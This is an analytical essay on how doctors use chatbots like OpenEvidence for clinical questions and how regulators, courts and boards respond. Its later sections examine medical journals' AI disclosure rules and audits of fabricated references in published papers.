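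## Chatbots as clinical reference and the response of medical regulators

Hospitals usually buy the software that drafts notes and replies to patients, so they can test it and set rules before doctors use it. A doctor with a question about a dose can skip these checks by opening a chatbot on a phone between patients. The answer may change the treatment, but the record shows only the prescription, not the chatbot's role in it.

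### What doctors use and what they ask

ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot answer medical questions, but American doctors seem to prefer OpenEvidence, a service built for clinicians. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) describe it in *OpenEvidence* as a search aid that always gives sources and answers questions typed in ordinary language, which can include details of a patient's case. The software searches medical literature, and a language model writes an answer from the results. That should prevent most invented references, but a model can still misread a real paper, as the legal research tools misread real cases.

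The Miami Herald reported that 45% of physicians in a 2025 survey of 1,000 used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of American doctors use its service daily, and the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* repeats that figure. That would be about 400,000 people, which looks high because even in June 2026 the service had only about 703,000 monthly active users, including nurses and physician assistants.

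The monthly count comes from a study published in JAMA on 15 October 2026, which Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises. In January 2024 the count was 355. Just over half of the 270 million queries in the study concerned clinical decisions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary, reports that 33.1% were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis, although most published tests of these tools cover diagnosis and exam questions.

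Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions fell outside the doctor's own field. Doctors most need a reference work for such questions, but a wrong answer is also hardest for them to spot. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right. Three of them work for OpenEvidence, which licenses articles from the JAMA journals, published by the American Medical Association (AMA).

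British figures are lower, at least for family doctors (GPs). *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,005 GPs in January 2025. A quarter used generative AI in their practice, up from a fifth a year earlier, and most of these used ChatGPT. Only 67 GPs (7% of the sample) used generative AI to suggest diagnoses, and 61 (6%) used it to suggest treatments. Figures in the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, from a larger survey later that year, imply that about 8% of GPs used AI for clinical decisions.

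The Royal College of Physicians, which mainly represents hospital doctors, got a very different result. Of its 305 respondents, 69% said they used personal access to ChatGPT or Copilot for clinical questions. Doctors interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, and "clinical questions" could include looking up a guideline. The share of British doctors who consult chatbots about patients is therefore very uncertain.

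### Use without the hospital's approval

In a 2025 meeting with OpenEvidence's leaders, executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, learned that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used the company's tool regularly.

Most British GPs had little direction from their employers on using AI. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI, but only 3% said their employer had prohibited it, and 95% had received no training from their employer. The few GPs whose employers prohibited the tools were more likely than others to use them. Perhaps these employers banned AI because they found staff using it, but the bans evidently did not stop everyone. According to DJS Research's *Just over a quarter of GPs now use AI in the workplace* (2025), 13% of GPs used only tools that their practice supplied, 11% used only tools they had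 obtained themselves, and 4% used both. More than half of the users had therefore obtained at least one tool themselves.

American policies are not much clearer. In a survey by Doximity, a company that sells services to doctors, 8% of physicians said their institution's process for making decisions about AI was clear, and 47% said it was still evolving.

A personal account creates a privacy problem even if every answer is correct. A hospital can negotiate a contract that limits what a supplier does with patients' data, but a doctor who signs up alone normally has to accept the standard terms. In the 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided.

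Hospitals may soon regain some control. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reported on 4 December that the company was offering hospitals free systemwide deployment, connected to their electronic records. A hospital that accepts can set terms for everyone who works there. But if the product is free and a third of the doctors already use it, the hospital may never compare it with other suppliers' products, as it normally would before a purchase.

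### Guidance and binding rules

Professional bodies began responding within a year of ChatGPT's release, but little of what they published is directly enforceable against doctors. The table lists the main American and British documents by date. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license American doctors. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI is an industry group that includes health systems and technology companies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors in the United Kingdom.

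| Date | Body | Main audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | American Medical Association | Doctors, hospitals, lawmakers | None |
| January 2024 | General Medical Council | UK doctors | Binding professional standards, not specific to AI |
| April 2024 | Federation of State Medical Boards | Medical boards and doctors | Advisory, but boards can discipline doctors under state law |
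| September 2025 | Texas legislature | Texas practitioners | Statute |
| September 2025 | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals and clinics | Voluntary |
| January 2026 | Food and Drug Administration | Software makers | Non-binding reading of a binding statute |

The AMA's principles called on health care organisations to set policies on generative AI before adopting it. This assumes that the organisation does the adopting, which was not how OpenEvidence reached Mount Sinai. The principles also called for disclosure and documentation when AI directly affects a patient's care. The association, which represents doctors, also wanted to limit their liability for using AI.

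A statement by the Federation of State Medical Boards holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give an evidence-based rationale, and following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who uses AI but departs from its advice should document why. The federation cannot discipline doctors, but its member boards can, so the statement is a good indication of how a board might judge a complaint.

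The GMC has relied on its general standards, *Good medical practice*, whose current edition took effect on 30 January 2024. Doctors must be competent, work within the limits of their competence, and answer for their decisions, including those they make with the help of AI. The GMC's approach resembles that of the English judges who saw no need for a separate AI certificate.

A more specific Texas law took effect on 1 September 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including for treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, to review the records the AI creates and tell their patients about the AI. It probably does not cover a doctor who asks a general question about a drug without mentioning a patient.

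The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance for institutions. It recommends that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, protect patients' data, monitor how tools perform after installation, train staff, and report safety problems confidentially. Compliance is voluntary, but many American hospitals use Joint Commission accreditation to qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. If the commission made the guidance an accreditation standard, few of those hospitals could ignore it.

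The FDA's guidance concerns which products it will regulate. A 2016 statute exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software. This gives companies a legal reason to show their sources, though the FDA does not check each exempt product's answers before doctors use them. The agency's previous guidance, from 2022, treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as outside the exemption. In January 2026 the agency said it would generally not enforce device rules against such software if only one option was clinically appropriate and the product met the other conditions.

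Doctors must answer for what they do with a chatbot's advice, but these regulators have not given them a standard way to check it that is comparable to a lawyer's routine of opening every cited case. The obvious candidate is reading the sources the chatbot cites.

### What doctors do with good and bad advice

Physicians who check an AI system's sources may still be misled by its answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

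The system was wrong in 48 cases where the physician had started with the right answer. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because the sources weren't assigned at random, the wrong answers that came with convincing sources may have been more plausible to begin with. The result still raises a problem for the FDA's test, because these physicians could and did review the basis for the recommendation, yet many gave up a correct answer.

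Researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, to test how deliberately wrong advice affects doctors. In summer 2025, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, worked through six written cases with the option of consulting GPT-4o's recommendations. Half were offered unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

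Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If those errors did not affect scores in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. The training evidently did not protect these doctors well. But every participant had access to AI, so we cannot tell from the trial whether they would have done better without it. A real model also would not be designed to make a serious error in half of its answers.

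Doctors also ignore good advice from models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), an early American trial, found that giving doctors a model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Results have since improved. In April 2026, for an expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American generalists six cases each, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They wrote better plans when they could use AI.

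Many AI systems working alone scored higher still. Only 72 of the 101 doctors sent the supplied chatbot any messages, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. They often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their own answers and GPT-5.4's. The scoring may have been somewhat unfair to doctors who write briefly, because the grading software often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. Wu and colleagues did not plant errors, so their trial measures the harm of ignoring AI better than the harm of trusting it.

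These were all written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial with real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and involved 103 clinical officers. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half of those in the trial had a language model built into their record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was also compatible with no effect.

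An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6%. Urging staff in that clinic network to be more sceptical of AI could well have made care worse.

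A norm that only requires doctors to check a model's output before relying on it addresses half of the problem. Doctors also need to know when to change a plan because of something the model flagged, and none of the guidance helps much with that.

### Discipline and negligence claims

By early December 2026, there was no widely known disciplinary decision or negligence judgment in which a clinician's use of a language model was the deciding issue. Hospital lawyers therefore had no medical counterpart to *Mata* or *Crabill* to cite in training. There may well be a little-noticed ruling, a confidential settlement or a private warning from a medical board. The Californian lawsuits over AI scribes concern consent to recording, not what happens when a doctor follows bad advice.

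Negligence claims often take years to reach judgment, and most of the growth in OpenEvidence's use came after 2024. A patient would also have to discover that the doctor had consulted a chatbot. If the patient sued, the doctor's saved questions and the chatbot's answers could become evidence, even if the medical record never mentioned them.

Doctors are aware of the uncertainty about liability. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, 31% put clear rules on liability first, more than chose any other action. British GPs also told the Nuffield Trust that they worried about professional liability.

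A medical board can discipline a doctor for careless practice before anyone is hurt, whereas a patient who sues for negligence must prove that poor care caused harm. A doctor who copies a correct dose from a chatbot without checking it would therefore not be liable for negligence, but the federation's statement gives a board grounds to treat the copying as careless. The board's power is closer to that of a judge under Rule 11, who can penalise a lawyer for a fake citation even if it deceived nobody.

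### How the standard of care could change

Under the English test from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that judges may reject a practice that has no logical basis. American states vary, but most also give weight to custom.

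On either approach, the standard of care probably already permits a doctor to consult a chatbot. Many respectable doctors do so, and doctors have always consulted textbooks and colleagues, and these are sometimes wrong too. How much checking the standard requires is a harder question, and there is little custom for a court to examine. The surveys measure how many doctors use these tools, but not how many open the references the tools cite.

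A court or board could still find particular uses unacceptable. The case for forbidding a use is strongest when the doctor cannot judge the answer, as when a specialist asks a general chatbot about an unfamiliar drug for a child and prescribes the dose it gives. The Pakistani trial suggests that neither a medical degree nor a short course in AI reliably protects doctors against plausible errors. Entering identifiable details into a personal account may also breach confidentiality, even if the answer is good.

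Supporters of wider use reply that chatbots should be compared with the realistic alternative. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. That comparison is too favorable to the software, since a doctor without AI would normally look the question up elsewhere or refer the patient. But a specialist's appointment may be months away, and a doctor who isn't allowed to ask a chatbot could end up guessing. A general ban would also be hard to enforce on people's own phones.

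Courts might someday require doctors to consult a chatbot even if most doctors don't, since judges have occasionally demanded more than a profession's custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios that could have warned of a storm, although most tugs had none. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court found eye specialists negligent for not giving a patient in her early thirties a simple glaucoma test, although specialists did not routinely test people under 40. The judges stressed that the test was cheap and harmless and that the disease could cause blindness.

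A patient's lawyer could make the same argument if a doctor missed a diagnosis that a chatbot would have suggested. The model in the Kenyan trial cost about four US cents per patient. If most doctors come to use such tools routinely, a doctor who refuses will also look increasingly unusual.

The analogy with *Helling* is weak for now, because AI advice can lead doctors to abandon correct diagnoses, a risk that a glaucoma test does not carry. The Kenyan trial found no significant improvement in patients' outcomes, and better written plans do not prove better health. The benefit also depends on the physician's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. A duty to consult AI would therefore make most sense for a defined task, such as checking for dangerous drug interactions,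 once trials had shown a benefit to patients, and for generalists before specialists.

Liability also affects how doctors use the advice they get. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that the law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who departs from standard care on a machine's advice risks a lawsuit if the patient is harmed, while one who ignores good but unconventional advice is fairly safe. Once asking a chatbot is routine, the incentive could reverse. A doctor who overrode a correct suggestion would face a written record of it in court, and the federation of medical boards already wants doctors to document such disagreements. Some doctors might then defer to the model when they should not, and others might avoid asking it about difficult cases.

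## Medical journals and fabricated references

A doctor who checks a chatbot's answer by reading the papers it cites also depends on the references in those papers. Since 2023, a growing number of published papers have cited work that does not exist. Medical journals adopted AI rules before courts or medical boards did, but authors have widely ignored the rule on disclosing AI use, and editors rarely checked references until recently.

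### Rules within nine weeks

By January 2023, PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, listed ChatGPT as an author, according to the AMA. On 26 January, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals banned ChatGPT and other AI tools from any work the journals accept (Becker's Hospital Review, *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*). In *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, Thorp (2023) argued that machines are only tools and that the final product must come from a human mind.

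JAMA's editors published their own policy five days later, in *Nonhuman "Authors" and Implications for the Integrity of Scientific Publication* (Flanagin, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues, 2023). The policy discouraged AI-generated text but allowed it if authors described it and named the tool. According to a summary in Discoveries in Health Policy (2023), AI could not be an author, and human authors had to take responsibility for whatever it generated.

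The ban at *Science* lasted less than ten months. Guidelines of 16 November 2023, quoted by EdCentral, allow authors to use AI to help write a paper if they say so in the cover letter and acknowledgements. They should also disclose the tool, its version and the full prompt. Editors had no reliable way to tell whether a manuscript complied with the ban, which may be one reason they dropped it.

In May 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group whose recommendations thousands of journals say they follow, added guidance on AI to its recommendations, as EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023) noted. The recommendations are not binding on their own, but a journal that adopts them can refuse to publish an author who ignores them.

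The journals settled on three rules. Authors may not list a chatbot as an author, because it cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. They must disclose whether and how they used AI, both in the cover letter and in the paper. They remain responsible for everything they submit, including text that a model wrote. Courts have mostly required either disclosure or checks, whereas the journals asked for both. Editors can enforce the authorship rule by reading the list of authors, but they can't see whether an author used a chatbot or looked up the references.

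The committee expanded its advice in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors might not disclose AI use even when asked.

### How much use goes undisclosed

Researchers can estimate how often authors use AI from changes in vocabulary. Words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delves", suddenly became more common in abstracts after its release. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues measured this increase the way epidemiologists estimate excess deaths. Suppose 2% of abstracts contained at least one word from a chosen list before 2023, and 15% do now. If nothing else changed, authors used AI on at least 13% of abstracts. Kobak's team analysed more than 15 million PubMed abstracts and estimated that authors had used a language model on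 at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

Such estimates can be too low because they miss AI text that avoids the listed words, or too high because people pick up new words from what they read. They also cannot identify individual papers or distinguish an author who asked a chatbot to correct the grammar from one who asked it to write the discussion. Detectors that analyze one document at a time can identify individual papers, but they sometimes flag text that a person wrote unaided.

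The American Association for Cancer Research ran an AI-text detector on submissions to its journals, and it flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. The association required authors to disclose their use of AI, but fewer than a quarter had done so.

Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2026) found an even larger gap between AI use and disclosure in published papers. About 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure, but AI-assisted writing increased about as much in those journals as in the rest. They searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use. This search misses disclosures made only in a cover letter, but these are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

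Some authors who didn't disclose AI use may not have broken any rule. Journals differ on which uses authors must report, and the ICMJE's editors regard AI spelling and grammar checks as generally acceptable. But even if nine in ten of the authors in Kobak's estimate used AI only to polish their English, the rest would account for 1.35% of papers, more than ten times the share that He and Bu found disclosing any use. Disclosure may make reviewers suspicious, and authors who don't disclose are unlikely to be caught.

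### The audit of 111 million references

Fabricated references are easier to verify than AI-written prose because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for a journal. The fourth, PubMed Central, archives published biomedical papers, and the researchers took a random tenth of those from 2020 to 2025.

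The researchers first searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as web pages, and corrected titles that the software had misread. That left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers searched for those in Google Scholar and put any they still could not find into the final pool.

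Many unmatched references are real works that the databases lack or the software misread, so the researchers did not count them all as hallucinations. Because the unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, they used it as a baseline and counted only the later excess. If 1% of references failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.3% fail now, the estimated share of hallucinated references is 0.3%.

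| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references, assuming the trend through August continued for the rest of the year. Zhao and colleagues call this conservative because they checked only whether a title existed and were lenient about spelling. They also accepted a missing work as real if several papers had cited it, so a fake that other authors had copied could pass. But the method would also count failed matches from any other new cause as hallucinations. AI is probably the main cause, since arXiv papers whose abstracts looked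 more AI-written also had more missing references.

The fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. In each collection, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, but papers with at least half their references unmatched remained rare. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates and the least influential tenth had higher rates, with no clear pattern in between.

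### Why a second audit found far fewer

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, published from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. They identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, fewer in three years than Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025 alone.

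The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only the 77% of references that had a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so it could enter their sample only if a person or a program had attached another paper's identifier to it. They also counted individual fakes instead of estimating an excess. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the system had classified them, and the results implied that about 91% of the references it called fabricated really were. But this test could not show how many fakes the system had missed.

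The letter is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

A third count falls between the two. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports an analysis of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by *Nature*'s reporters and Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. The software ranked the publications by risk, and the reporters checked the 100 riskiest by hand. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one reference to work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, or one publication in 62. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications would contain such a reference. The true rate is probably higher because the reporters did not check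 the rest of the sample by hand.

Both large audits found a steep rise in fabricated references from mid-2024. In an interview with a Chinese newspaper, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz attributed the timing to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually takes to reach publication. That delay cannot be the whole explanation, because preprints appear much sooner and show a similar rise. Zhao and colleagues suggested that authors had begun using AI search and research assistants that compile references automatically.

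Authors can also end up with a fabricated reference without asking a chatbot for any. Topaz told the same newspaper that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every citation, knowing the risk. A journal editor still found a false reference that the chatbot had added. Authors have to check citations after the last use of AI, which is easy to forget when they are using it only to edit prose.

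### What moderators and reviewers let through

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. So moderation stopped some hallucinated references, probably because the manuscripts containing them had other faults, but an estimated 78.8% still got through.

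To test whether journals catch hallucinated references, the researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references in the preprints. Peer reviewers evidently do not look up many references, which is understandable, since they are unpaid and biomedical papers in the audit averaged about 51 references each.

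The 85.3% figure excludes rejected manuscripts, including any that journals rejected over a fake reference. Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that his software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large proportion. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is compatible with the 85.3% figure. Editors may well reject many bad manuscripts while rarely correcting the reference lists of those they accept. A rejected author can also send the same reference list to another journal.

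### Correction, retraction or nothing

Until early 2026, journals usually did nothing about a fabricated reference they had published. Retraction Watch, a site that covers withdrawn research, reported in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified. Many of those papers were recent, and in most cases the publisher may not have known. But journals do not always act even when they know. A November 2025 paper in a Springer Nature pharmacy journal cited a non-existent *Nature* article attributed to a co-founder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch reported in *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) that the journal had still not updated the paper.

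Other journals have acted quickly. In January 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported that an article in the *International Dental Journal* contained a garbled reference to his work, and the journal corrected it in March. A co-author said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the error did not affect the paper's conclusions. Publishers have also retracted several papers and books over hallucinated references.

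Editors disagree about how journals should respond. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors accept responsibility for the entire paper, and that retractions would make others check more carefully. Topaz would retract only when the fabricated references are central to the conclusions, as they may be in a paper from his audit in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. He thinks correction is more proportionate for papers with one or two incidental fabrications, which made up 91% of the papers he found.

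Topaz's position seems better for patients when a paper reports original data, because retracting a sound clinical trial over one fake reference would remove useful evidence. It is less reassuring for review articles, where the cited papers are the evidence. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers in his audit, and guideline writers rely on them. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini proposed in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) that a fake reference could amount to fabricated data when citations serve as data, as they do in a review. PLOS, a large open-access publisher, does not treat every fake reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent and is for the author's institution to judge.

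Publishers are often stricter before publication. Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Sabine Kleinert, who oversees research integrity at the Lancet journals, told a Chinese newspaper that the journals would reject a paper over inappropriate hallucinated references even after accepting it (林, 2026, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*).

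### Automated checks in 2026

Automated reference checks became common at large publishers in 2026 but were not yet routine across medical journals. Kleinert said that the Lancet journals screen new submissions for references they cannot verify in databases, and check again during editing. The open-access publisher Frontiers has built its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. In May, PLOS was still "exploring options" for screening all its journals.

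Software cannot yet identify fabricated references on its own. In *Nature*'s investigation, all the flagged references were genuine in 22 of the 100 most suspicious publications. Small error rates also add up over a long reference list. Zhao and colleagues still had 1.54% of references unmatched before they consulted Google Scholar. An editor who stopped there would have to investigate nearly one reference per biomedical paper, and most of those references would be real.

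Requiring a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to papers, would help if software also compared the cited title with the title of the paper the DOI leads to. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o to write mental health reviews. It attached DOIs to 33 invented references, and 21 of those led to real but unrelated papers, so a program that tested only whether the links worked would have passed them.

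The databases are also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works they could not trace, listed only because other papers cite them. An author who searches for such a title will find it, much as lawyers could briefly have found the fake *Varghese* decision on Westlaw. If journals corrected their old papers, they would therefore also protect the databases that authors and editors use to check new ones.

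## How long each step took in law and in medicine

The table below lists the dated steps from both professions in chronological order, with the number of days from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to each step. Figures marked "about" are for steps dated only roughly or to the month.

| Date | Field | Step | Kind | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | Journals | *Science* journals ban AI text | Journal rule | 57 |
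| 31 January 2023 | Journals | JAMA's policy | Journal rule | 62 |
| Late May 2023 | Law | Judge Starr's standing order | Binding, one courtroom | about 180 |
| 22 June 2023 | Law | *Mata* penalty | Sanction | 204 |
| November 2023 | Medicine | American Medical Association's principles | Guidance | about 350 |
| 16 November 2023 | Law | State Bar of California's guidance | Guidance | 351 |
| 22 November 2023 | Law | Crabill's suspension | Sanction | 357 |
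| April 2024 | Medicine | Federation of State Medical Boards' statement | Guidance | about 500 |
| 29 July 2024 | Law | ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Guidance | 607 |
| 1 January 2025 | Medicine | California's law on AI messages to patients takes effect | Binding, statewide | 763 |
| 27 April 2025 | Medicine | NHS England's scribe guidance | Guidance | 879 |
| 31 July 2025 | Courts | US federal judiciary's interim guidance | Guidance | 974 |
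| 1 September 2025 | Medicine | Texas law on AI in diagnosis takes effect | Binding, statewide | 1,006 |
| 28 May 2026 | Law | Florida's supreme court adopts its filing rule | Binding, statewide | 1,275 |
| November 2026 | Law | Tenth Circuit's rule | Binding, one appeals court | about 1,450 |
| None by 5 December 2026 | Medicine | Widely known sanction over a clinician's use of a language model | Sanction | at least 1,466 |

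A journal's policy falls between guidance and a binding rule, because an editor can reject a paper but has no power over the author's licence to practise. The table leaves out changes in behaviour because nobody has established when they happened.

### Other starting points

The lags look quite different when counted from the first public failure. For journals, that was on 24 January 2023, when *Nature* reported on two preprints and two articles that named ChatGPT as an author, according to the American Medical Association's *AI in Scholarly Publishing* (2024). JAMA's policy followed a week later. The *Journal of Global Health* followed three days after JAMA by adopting recommendations from an association of medical editors, as Marušić (2023) explained in *JoGH policy on the use of artificial intelligence in scholarly manuscripts*.

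In law, a reasonable date is 26 May 2023, when Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023) required Steven Schwartz himself to explain the fake cases in *Mata* and the story was about to become national news. Medicine has no such obvious date. The earliest candidate is a lawsuit from late November 2025, in which a Sharp HealthCare patient alleged that his medical notes falsely recorded his consent to an AI scribe.

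The third possible start is when 30% of a profession used the technology. Surveys by the ABA and the State Bar of Texas both found 30% of lawyers using AI in 2024, so the middle of that year is a reasonable estimate for law. Among American doctors, the share using AI to summarise research rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in early 2026, which would put the 30% point in the second half of 2025 if the rise was steady. Academic authors may not have reached 30% by 2024. *Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing* cites an analysis of 950,965 papers that found increases in AI writing of between 6% and almost 20%, depending on the discipline.

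| Step | From ChatGPT's release | From first public failure | From 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA's policy | 2 months | 1 week | Over 18 months before |
| First penalty in law (*Mata*) | 7 months | 4 weeks | 12 months before |
| California bar's guidance | 12 months | 6 months | 7 months before |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | 20 months | 14 months | 1 month |
| Florida's statewide rule | 42 months | 36 months | 23 months |
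| Medical boards' statement | 17 months | 19 months before | Over a year before |
| California's law on AI messages | 25 months | 11 months before | At least 6 months before |
| First known penalty in medicine | At least 48 months | At least 12 months | At least 11 months |

Only one ranking of the two professions survives every change of starting point: law punished somebody long before medicine did.

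Which profession issued guidance faster depends on the starting point. The professions tie if the count starts at ChatGPT's release, since California's bar and the American Medical Association both acted in November 2023. Medicine looks extraordinarily quick if the count starts at the first public failure, mostly because confidentiality kept that failure from becoming public until after the guidance. The adoption figures also depend on what counts as AI. If any kind counts, more than 30% of doctors already used it in the 2023 survey, and the medical boards' statement would come after the 30% threshold instead of before it.

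Whether law or medicine adopted binding rules faster depends on how many people the rule covers. Starr bound the lawyers in his courtroom within six months, and medicine has no binding rule that came as quickly. But among statewide rules, California's law on messages to patients took effect 17 months before Florida's supreme court adopted its rule. California's law is also much easier to comply with, since it exempts any message that a clinician has reviewed.

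### Statements, rules and habits

Binding rules came before written statements as often as they came after them. Starr's order and the *Mata* penalty both came before any of the bar guidance in the table, and the *Science* journals banned AI text ten months before California's bar issued advice on it.

The number of people who have to agree predicts the order better. An editor or a single judge can act within days of deciding to. Ethics committees took a year or more, and statewide rules took two to three and a half years. Even so, deliberation accounts for little of Florida's 42 months. Only 104 days separated the first of the two local orders from the statewide rule, partly because the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) did not publish its amendments for comment first. For most of the 42 months, the court had not taken up the matter. In England, where the Civil Justice Council did consult,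 21 months passed between the decision to study the question and the final recommendations, which are still not binding.

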